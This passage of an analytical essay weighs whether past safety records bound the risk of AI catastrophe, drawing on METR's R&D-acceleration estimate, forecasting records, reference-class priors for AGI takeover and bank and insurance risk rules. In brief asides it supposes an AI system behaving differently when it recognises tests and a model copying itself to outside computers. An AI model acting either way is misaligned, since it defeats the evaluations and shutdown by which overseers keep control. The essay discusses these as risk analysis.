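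In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks are badly misleading. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear or impossible tasks. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 to 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR's testers don't know the project and may take up to ten times as long as a specialist who does. Even after a full tenfold correction, the benchmark estimates would be three or four times too long.

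Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran a similar check of AI models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

An 80% success rate is a bigger obstacle for an organisation that wants to stop checking an agent's work than for someone who can keep trying. Even a system with a 10% chance of success per attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Low reliability therefore helps keep people in charge of important steps, but it protects less against misuse when failed attempts take little time or money and are hard to detect.

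### Whether AI has doubled the speed of AI research

One objection to the third step, that no AI developer has shown a sustained doubling of its research speed, became harder to make in late 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR's staff had access to internal data and interviewed about 15 people at the company.

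The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also gives METR's results under other methods. According to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's version of the index rose by 16.4 points per year from August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points per year since late 2024. The last row of the table divides 16.4 by 14.

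| Comparison | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same index under other methods | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR's result with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement on Anthropic | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| OpenAI's index compared with Epoch's trend | 1.2 |

METR offers two explanations for why the result is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's caveats, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If METR chose October 2025 as the dividing date because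 scores rose faster afterwards, the confidence interval is also too narrow, as with any search for a structural break.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. These views are partly compatible, because spending pays for staff, data and experiments as well as compute.

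Outsiders can't resolve the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision by saying that publishing the details might help other developers go faster, but he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic had told the public in August that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. The uncertainty is too large for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter.

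The evidence covers only one year at one company, so it does not establish a sustained doubling across the industry. But the absence of such a doubling is no longer good evidence that AI is changing slowly.

Whether people still carry out the important steps is a separate question. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people supervised the work Claude led. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's finding that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting human researchers.

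Larger claims about productivity deserve less weight. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. A person who writes code eight times as fast may still spend most of the day deciding what to write or waiting for an experiment.

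### Slower change outside the laboratories

Most businesses are changing much more slowly than AI developers. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on answers to the same Census question. In a McKinsey survey published that month, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

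Faster revenue growth suggests faster adoption, but total revenue can grow faster even when no single company does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. For example, if one company with 90% of the revenue grows 3.5-fold every year and a rival with the other 10% grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the rival's share increases. Todd identifies this effect in the real figures, with OpenAI growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold.

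Heavy use by a few customers can also raise revenue while most firms use little AI. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth.

AI systems' abilities have changed so quickly that experience from a few years ago is a poor guide to the newest systems. Human control of important steps is weakening in AI research, though people still make most of the main decisions there. The protection provided by slow adoption has weakened least. The third step of the argument is therefore well supported for dangers that could arise inside a laboratory or from one skilled user, but much less so for dangers that require society to depend on AI.

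### How well people have forecast AI progress

Many forecasts of AI progress have now come due, providing a partial test of reasoning from past rates. In 2025 the old trend predicted progress well. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had found some arguments for a sudden jump fairly convincing, and such a jump could have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Extending the seven-month trend from o3 in April would have given about 2 hours 40 minutes. Greenblatt (2025) concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, without any very large jump.

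A year later, the surprise was in the other direction. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Greenblatt had expected research to run only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026.

Broader groups of forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on earlier questions. Its 2025 review of their accuracy covered four measures of AI progress, including whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%, but two companies' systems did it in July 2025. Across all four measures, superforecasters gave the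 actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and specialists 24.6%.

All four results came from the same burst of progress in language models, so they count as fewer than four independent tests. Even so, the institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

Some forecasters have made the opposite error. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding and then AI research by the end of 2027. Early in 2026 its authors estimated that the measures they could quantify had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario was taking about 18 months. Naam says the original scenario overestimates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can complete.

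Mowshowitz nevertheless says the twofold speed-up that METR found is several months ahead of the scenario. These assessments can all be right because they measure benchmark scores, useful work and research speed, which can advance at different rates.

The forecasts show that people can go wrong both by extending an old trend and by predicting a break from it. They do not measure how accurately anyone predicts catastrophes. Progress makes AI more capable, but the chance of a catastrophe also depends on what systems try to do, who uses them and how well people defend against them. The 2025 review found no clear relation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term existential risk.

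Suppose someone expects very advanced AI to arrive in 2050 and thinks there is a 5% chance that its arrival leads to catastrophe. If it arrives in 2035, their forecast of progress was 15 years off, but the 5% could still be right. A faster arrival might raise the risk by leaving less time for safeguards, but how much is a separate judgement. Even if they had given such fast progress only a 10% chance, it would be a mistake to multiply their estimate of catastrophe by ten because that progress happened.

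### Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI breaks with the history of technology. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it. They contrast this view with utopian and dystopian views that treat AI as something like a separate species.

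Their main reason is that invention alone changes little. In slides on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products that use it and from the slow process by which people adopt those products and adapt to them. For example, a language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. After programmers start using the editor, companies still have to reorganise their work before they get the full benefit.

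If each stage takes years, people have time to notice problems and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to require that a system perform reliably on less important tasks before trusting it with more important ones.

*ai is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first and that some of the essay's policy conclusions may be right. It objects that gradual arrival does not show that AI is normal or continuous with past technologies. Even when a process changes gradually, its past record can become a poor guide to its current risk. A risk that doubles every year is about 1,000 times as large after ten years, even if nobody notices a sudden jump.

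Gradual adoption is still a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run most of the economy. It offers less protection when a developer uses a new model internally, because internal use requires no products or customers. Good performance on less important tasks also does not show how a system will behave with more power. Ariane 4's flights were a long record of reliable performance under easier conditions too, and an AI system might behave differently if it recognised which tasks were tests. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore works best if organisations increase a system's responsibilities in small steps and check it again after each one.

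### False alarms about earlier technologies

People have often feared that a new technology would bring disaster. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that moved genes between organisms, because the experiments might create new diseases. Research resumed under safety rules, and the feared epidemics never came. Many people expected widespread computer failures on January 1, 2000, but few serious ones occurred. Someone who counts these cases might reasonably expect fears about AI to prove exaggerated too.

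A count of past false alarms is hard to interpret because prevention can make a correct warning look false. Companies and governments spent years repairing software before 2000, so the lack of major failures that New Year does not show what would have happened without the repairs. Lists of false alarms also tend to leave out warnings that proved right, such as Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland's 1974 warning that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. No list could include a technology that ended humanity, because nobody would be left to record it.

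Even a generous count of false alarms is too small to establish that the next warning has a very low probability of being true. Suppose historians found 20 comparable warnings of catastrophe, all false, and none where prevention had averted the catastrophe. Laplace's rule would put the chance that the next one is true at 1/22, or 4.5%, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of 15%. The history of false alarms is a good reason not to accept every warning, but a 4.5% chance of catastrophe would still justify expensive precautions.

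Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the burning air would lose energy too quickly for the reaction to spread. This was far better evidence than any list of earlier fears, because it concerned the feared process itself. Researchers have no comparably complete theory of how advanced AI systems will behave, so they can neither confirm nor dismiss the danger from AI in this way.

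### Whether anything new would discredit a record

Every trial differs from earlier ones in some way. If any difference were enough to dismiss a record, insurers and hospitals could never estimate a risk. Critics could fairly raise this objection to someone who said only that AI is "unprecedented".

The four-step argument names conditions that plausibly kept the risk low and requires evidence that they are changing. If an airline doubles the weight its aircraft carry, its safety record becomes doubtful because weight affects whether a plane can fly. Fitting new seat covers doesn't cast the same doubt, since there is no reason to think the old covers were preventing crashes. The same kinds of advance evidence apply to AI as to the earlier cases: a known mechanism, a measured change in its inputs and a change in precursors.

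People can still misuse the argument by claiming that the next model is always different. Anyone making the argument can guard against this by stating beforehand what would make the record useful again. For example, time horizons might stop growing for several years while people continued to approve every important action. Quiet years would then count as evidence about a stable process, and after ten of them the upper limit on annual risk would be 26%. That is still high, but each further quiet year would lower it.

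Some existing AI records also remain useful. A hospital that has used one version of a model for one kind of scan can estimate how often that version will make mistakes on similar scans. And if very few people with the means to kill on a huge scale have tried to do so, that is some evidence about future users of AI. But easier access to those means might bring in people whom the old record did not include.

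### A bound on natural extinction

Humanity's own survival is a record that rapid technological change has left mostly intact, provided that people use it only for natural dangers. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used it to estimate the risk from all such dangers together, including asteroids, huge volcanic eruptions and causes nobody has identified. They started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of natural extinction is p and stays constant, the chance of surviving that long is

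(1 − p)^200,000

This chance is about 10% if the risk is 1 in 87,000 a year, and less than one in a million if the risk is 1 in 14,000. They concluded that the true risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. Using the roughly two million years that the genus *Homo* has survived, they put the likely limit ten times lower, at 1 in 870,000.

Observer selection could weaken these results, since only a species that has survived can make the calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore compared their limits with the extinction rates of other mammals, whose fossils people can study whether or not the species survived. The rates were consistent with the limits, so they thought selection was unlikely to have distorted the result much.

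The 200,000-year record remains informative about asteroids because nothing people have built since 1945 makes one more likely to hit the Earth. It is a little less reliable for natural diseases, which can now spread by air travel and through much larger cities. It can't bound the risk from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or AI, because none of them existed for nearly all of that time.

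## What probability remains when the record no longer applies

Humanity's long survival puts an upper limit on the risk from asteroids but not on the risk from AI. The missing limit doesn't show that the risk from AI is high, because the record is consistent with an annual risk of one in a billion as well as one of 10%. The new rate in the earlier two-part formula has to be estimated from something else, such as similar cases, a theory of how the disaster would happen, or somebody's judgement.

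Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, considered all three sources for the risk of human extinction and found none good enough to guide governments. Their concern is with laws, such as limits on the open release of AI models, that burden people who may reasonably doubt the danger. They think a government owes those people an explanation and that a number alone is not enough. They don't object to extinction forecasts as academic work or as help with private decisions.

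### Three ways to get a number

*Inductive* estimates use past cases. Choosing a different set of drivers might change a car insurer's estimate by about 20%, a difference small enough for its business to tolerate. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

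*Deductive* estimates use a theory. This works well for asteroid impacts, because scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it matches the human brain, but this assumption is much less certain than the physics of impacts, and the estimates don't cover loss of control.

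That leaves *subjective* estimates, which rest on forecasters' own judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

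Modest disagreements can produce a spread that wide. If extinction requires five things to go wrong in turn, someone who gives each a 30% chance gets an overall probability of 0.24%, someone who says 50% gets 3.1%, and someone who says 65% gets 11.6%. Those results are close to the AI experts' lower quartile, median and upper quartile. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that they mostly weren't using quantitative models.

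### Can a track record show whom to trust?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments would not find out which forecasters exaggerate rare dangers by looking at their accuracy on other questions. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Each forecast is scored by the *logarithmic rule*, which takes the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. They calculate that each forecaster would have to make around a hundred million forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of scoring higher.

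Much of that difficulty comes from the set-up. The two forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred is about an event rarer than 1%. If both answered the same questions about such rare events, roughly a thousand would be enough. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to events that happen once in a million trials, the rule of three implies that about 300 such forecasts without an event would expose the error. Insurers can run that test because they have plenty of rare events to forecast. Nobody can list 300 events similar to extinction from AI, so the objection still holds in the case that matters, but the obstacle is the lack of a reference class.

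They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives forecasters a reason not to estimate zero, since a forecaster who gives an event no chance incurs an infinite penalty if it happens.

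That incentive distorts forecasts less than it seems to. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the risk is 0.01% and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 10%. The logarithmic rule rewards her for reporting the average, about 1%, although her median is only 0.01%. The average is the right figure for someone deciding whether to buy protection, because even a small chance that the process has changed can account for most of the risk. The selection effects are a better reason for suspicion, although nobody has measured how large they are.

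### Why unreliable doesn't mean negligible

A reader's comment below the essay makes the obvious objection that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is tiny. The same uncertainty makes it hard for Narayanan and Kapoor to justify their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, a claim they promised to defend in a later essay.

They answer that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom, so they left out possible reasons why the risk might be underestimated. Putting the burden of proof there may be a good rule for making laws, but it doesn't change the probability. For example, a court should acquit a defendant whom the jury thinks is 60% likely to be guilty, but that probability is still a good reason for his neighbours not to lend him their keys.

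Governments can't avoid judging a risk by refusing to give a number, since doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is too small to justify the available precautions. Avoiding numbers can also hide disagreements. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as optimistic about AI because she put the risk of disaster at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this to show how differently people interpret the same figure, and say they would call an estimate optimistic only if it were about a thousand times lower. But without her figure, nobody would have known how much her optimism differed from theirs.

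They still recommend that governments adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. Whether such policies are enough depends on how high the range goes.

### A range from reference classes

Zach Freitas-Groff tried to find that range from past cases. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looks for *priors*, which are starting probabilities that a person can adjust after considering more specific arguments. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities like a person's, and he considers a superhuman version of it. His figures for the risk of human extinction over 50 years include these:

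| Reference class | Range of estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other species after a more intelligent one appears | 0–67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61–6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Products with serious defects | near 0–58.5% | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| Incidents with existing AI systems | 0–0.10% | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0–0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |

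Both averages give more weight to the cases he finds more relevant. Across classes, he gives the most weight to the effects of intelligent species, followed by the known extinction threats. His estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interprets and combines the classes, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%.

He calls the exercise rough and urges readers not to treat it as final. It contains at least one error, because the geometric mean for existing AI systems is higher than the highest estimate in that class, which is impossible for an average. He had already said that the distributions behind that class fit poorly.

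The estimate depends heavily on the choice of class, and the mean for intelligent species is more than 1,200 times the mean for known extinction threats. Even within one class, the same fact can support very different estimates. About half of the species of *megafauna*, or very large animals, died out soon after humans arrived. If the relevant class is humans alone, the estimate is 50%. If it is the eight species of great ape, the average is 6.25%, because as far as Freitas-Groff knows the other seven caused no extinctions. The average over about 450 species of primate is 0.11%.

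None of the inventions that once seemed threatening has caused human extinction, so an estimate based on them depends on the starting assumption, as it does for any event that has never occurred. Freitas-Groff uses a common alternative to Laplace's rule that gives a probability of 0.5/(n + 1) after n harmless cases. After 20 false alarms, this gives 2.4%, while Laplace's rule gives 4.5%. Which inventions once seemed threatening is also a matter of opinion.

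Even so, the exercise shows what someone has to believe in order to defend a high or low estimate. Suppose a reader considers only two classes, intelligent species and known extinction threats, and gives the first a weight of w. Using the arithmetic means, the risk is

w × 6.7% + (1 − w) × 0.0054%

To reach an estimate below 1 in 10,000, the reader must give the comparison with intelligent species less than about a 1 in 1,400 chance of being the right one, and to reach one above 1%, at least a 15% chance. Someone who rejects the comparison completely, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, can reach a very low estimate, but must be very confident in doing so.

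The method of averaging also matters. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean of the two classes' risks is 3.3%, while the geometric mean is about 0.2%. The arithmetic mean better suits a reader who thinks one class is right but doesn't know which, because it weights each possible risk by its probability. A geometric mean is suited to combining several people's opinions about the same risk.

Freitas-Groff also estimates that AGI would control 5% to 60% of humanity's present resources. He expects this share to be much larger than the chance of extinction. The share isn't a probability of catastrophe, because people could willingly let AI manage many resources and be better off for it.

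### Estimates that depend on the starting theory

The essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that these disagreements would persist even among perfect reasoners. It calls a probability *canonical* if all reasonable scientific frameworks give nearly the same value from the available evidence. The chance of a huge asteroid impact is canonical, even though no human has seen one, because every new measurement of an orbit helps narrow the estimate.

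According to the essay, AI is different because rival theories fit the same history. Suppose one person thinks disaster is the natural result of building superintelligent AI and puts the risk at 50%, while another thinks institutions will adapt in time and puts it at 1%. If both expected the past few years to pass without a catastrophe, we can't use those years to judge which of them is right.

New evidence can even drive their estimates further apart. In the essay's example, a company releases a model that finds many unknown security flaws in software. The pessimist raises her estimate because she takes this as a sign that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's control over it. The optimist lowers his because he expects the news to frighten governments into acting before more dangerous systems arrive.

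But the optimist has now made a prediction that people can check. If he thought governments had an 80% chance of acting after such an event and she thought they had a 20% chance, then inaction is four times as probable on her view as on his. After three separate events without a response, the ratio is 64 to 1. He could admit he was wrong about governments and still expect companies to solve the problem, so his estimate of the chance of catastrophe might change much less than his confidence in regulators.

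The essay's claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would not settle the matter is too strong. A pessimist who expected a 1% risk each year would have given a thousand safe years a probability of about 1 in 23,000. The claim holds only for a pessimist who expected almost no risk in those years, and anyone who keeps postponing the danger in this way is no longer making a testable prediction.

Another difficulty is that people may be estimating different events. One common definition of existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but no one can observe that a loss is permanent, because people might recover later. Forecasters can avoid most of this problem by choosing a narrower event, such as extinction, but this leaves out some of the disasters they care about.

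The essay proposes that rival camps agree in advance on precursors and on what each would imply. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* similarly distinguishes *proximate* estimates, such as how often current safety techniques fail, from the *ultimate* estimate of extinction. Researchers can check proximate estimates against results. Combining them into a single figure for extinction takes further judgements, so it is more honest to give a range and state its assumptions than to give a single percentage.

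### What makes an argument a Pascal's mugging

Freitas-Groff says that, on his figures, the risk from AGI is not a *Pascal's mugging*, an argument in which an enormous stake makes up for a tiny and unsupported probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name, and Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) presents the idea as a short dialogue.

A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep any promise he makes. The wallet is worth one happy day, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. The expected gain is

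(1 / 10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion − 1 = 99 days

Pascal sees no flaw in this and hands over the wallet.

Pascal had reasoned better earlier in the conversation. He put the chance at 1 in 1,000 when the mugger offered to repay ten times the money, and called a repayment of 2,000 times much less likely. He forgot this when the offer changed to happy days, and kept the same probability while the promise grew a hundredfold. He also had no evidence for that probability. A second stranger could threaten to take away 1,000 quadrillion happy days if Pascal gave up the wallet, and Pascal would have no reason to think this less likely than the mugger's promise.

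The low end of Freitas-Groff's range, 1 in 10,000, is a trillion times as large as Pascal's probability. People routinely pay for protection against risks of that size. Some evidence also supports his estimates, although for the higher ones it consists largely of analogies that many people reject. His claim is therefore convincing about the size of the risk but weaker about the strength of the evidence.

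*Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* points out that whether the case for an action is a Pascal's mugging depends on the probability that the action changes the outcome, not on the size of the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and a donation would reduce that chance by a trillionth of its current value. The donation then has only a 1 in 10 trillion chance of preventing the catastrophe.

A tiny chance of making a difference can still be a good reason to act. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the example of an election with more than 10 million voters, in which one vote has less than about a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive. If the better party would bring each of 10 million people a benefit worth $1,000, a one-in-10-million chance of electing it is worth $1,000 in total. Elections provide evidence about both the chance and the size of the benefit, and Pascal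 lacked such evidence.

Evidence may not remove every difficulty. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks Pascal to buy him a pint in a pub, citing plausible facts about the long-term future and a realistic but minute chance that an everyday act will affect it. Pascal could reply that buying the pint is about as likely to harm the future as to help it. If he had evidence that these effects didn't cancel out, he would have to buy the pint or reject the rule of maximising expected value whatever the odds.

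Pascal's mugging, in which someone multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous made-up stake to justify a demand, can arise whether or not a safety record still applies. When a council opens an old bridge to heavy lorries, the bridge's record no longer applies, but an engineer's 5% estimate of collapse is too high to count as a mugging. Even if a process hasn't changed, a million safe trials can't rule out a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of disaster, which a mugger could still exploit.

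### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Consider a precaution that costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk of a 1,000-unit loss. If the probability of the loss is p, the expected gain is

0.1 × p × 1,000 − 1 = 100p − 1

The precaution is worth taking if p is above 1%. Because the loss is bounded, this is not a case of Pascal's mugging: nobody can justify the precaution by imagining an ever larger disaster.

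| Estimate of the risk | Probability | Expected gain from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of Freitas-Groff's range | 0.01% | −0.99 |
| Median superforecaster | 0.38% | −0.62 |
| Break-even | 1% | 0 |
| Median AI expert | 3% | 2 |
| High end of Freitas-Groff's range | 16.7% | 15.7 |

The forecasters' figures run to 2100 and Freitas-Groff's only to 2070, but the table shows that the disagreement matters because his range includes the break-even point. His range alone therefore isn't enough to decide.

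Calculating an expected value requires a weight for each possible probability. One choice is to give equal weight to each tenfold step, so that a risk between 0.01% and 0.1% is as likely as one between 0.1% and 1%. The average risk is then 2.2%, and the precaution has an expected gain of about 1.2 units. There is a 62% chance that the true risk is below 1% and the precaution isn't worth taking, but the possible savings if the risk is high outweigh this. Giving every percentage point equal weight would raise the average risk to 8.3%, so the choice of weights also needs to be justified.

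*Maximin* avoids weights by choosing the option with the best worst case. Applied to outcomes, it rules out the precaution, because the disaster may still happen and the loss would then be 1,001 instead of 1,000. Applied to probabilities, it favors the precaution. At 16.7%, the highest estimate, the expected loss is about 167 units without the precaution and 151 with it. This version of maximin uses only the highest estimate, so a single extreme forecaster could determine the policy.

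*Robust satisficing* chooses the option that meets a good-enough standard over the widest range of probabilities. Suppose a government wants to keep the expected loss, including the cost of any precaution, to no more than 50 units. It can do this without the precaution if the risk is at most 5%, and with the precaution if the risk is at most 5.4%, so the precaution is more robust. If the government instead allows an expected loss of only 5 units, the limits are 0.5% without the precaution and 0.44% with it. Doing nothing is then more robust, because the cost of the precaution uses up a fifth of the permitted loss.

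The range matters under all three rules, and each requires a different judgement. Expected value requires choosing the weights, maximin the ends of the range, and robust satisficing the standard to meet. For a modest precaution against a large loss, expected value seems the most sensible of the three, provided the government publishes its weights and checks whether other reasonable weights would change the decision.

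The kind of policy Narayanan and Kapoor propose can avoid the dispute. Suppose a cybersecurity programme costs 1 unit, saves 1.1 units by preventing ordinary crime and removes a hundredth of the catastrophic risk. It is worthwhile at every probability in the range, but at 16.7% it gains only 1.8 units, compared with 15.7 for the precaution. A government that limited itself to such policies would save money if the risk was tiny but miss most of the available protection if it was high.

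The effect of a precaution can be as uncertain as the risk. If it removes only a hundredth of the danger, the break-even probability rises from 1% to 10%. If it makes the danger worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to do, no probability is high enough to justify it. Another comment on their essay notes that forecasters who estimate the probability of doom seldom specify which precautions they assume. A forecaster may give a low figure because she expects governments to act. If governments then didn't act because the figure was low, it would be too low.

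### Bank rules based on periods of stress

Banks face the same problem whenever their recent records omit a crisis. In 2009 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, added *stressed value at risk* to its capital rules. A bank calculates what its current positions could lose under recent market conditions and under those of a year of severe stress, such as 2008. It must hold capital against both.

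In the earlier example of a bank whose standard deviation jumped from 1 to 3, the ordinary VaR estimate was still 2.3 on the day of the change. If the bank had previously lived through a year with a standard deviation of 3, its stressed VaR would have been 7.0. The two add up to 9.3, and a loss that large would occur on only about one day in 1,000 after the change. The actual rule uses ten-day losses and multiplies each part by at least three.

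The bank needs a past crisis that resembles the next one, though it doesn't have to know when the next one will come. A bank following the rule in 2006 might have used 1998 as its year of stress, but American house prices didn't fall nationally that year. Later Basel rules address part of this problem. If a bank can't find enough real prices for something that affects its positions, it has to remove that risk from its main model and hold capital against a separate stress scenario.

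Scenario tests can go beyond anything in the record. In 2025 the Federal Reserve asked whether large American banks could survive a recession in which unemployment reached 10% and house prices fell by 33%. That fall is more than twice as large as the one in Lehman Brothers' "meltdown" scenario of 2005. Unlike Lehman, the Federal Reserve gives its scenario no probability, and it uses the results to set how much capital banks must hold.

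This approach uses a good conditional forecast even when nobody agrees how likely the condition is. An AI developer could similarly rehearse what its staff would do if a model copied itself to outside computers, and measure how long they took to shut it down. The weakness is that somebody has to think of the right scenario and make it severe enough.

### How insurers treat AI losses

Insurers need a probability to price a risk, but they can limit how much they might have to pay. In May 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that insurers at Lloyd's of London had begun to offer cover, developed by the company Armilla, for losses caused by faulty AI tools. It pays if a tool performs worse than expected, for example if the share of correct information a chatbot gives falls from 95% to 85%. The insurers are in effect covering a change in the process, which they can do because someone has measured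 the tool's performance beforehand.

Other insurers have prepared to stop covering AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded AI-related claims. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The existence of these exclusions doesn't show how many customers have lost cover, since insurers can choose whether to use them.

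An exclusion also doesn't show that an insurer thinks losses are likely. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and has less than a 1 in 500 chance of paying more than $20 million. If the claims would instead all come from a fault in an AI model that every company uses, the expected payment is still $10 million, but there is a 1% chance of paying $1 billion in a single year. An insurer might reasonably refuse to cover that risk even if it knew the probability exactly.

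AI developers may need more cover than insurers will sell. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would not cover a series of multibillion-dollar claims. The prices of these policies do not reflect the risk of extinction, because the policies cover lawsuits and business losses, and nobody could make or pay a claim after extinction.
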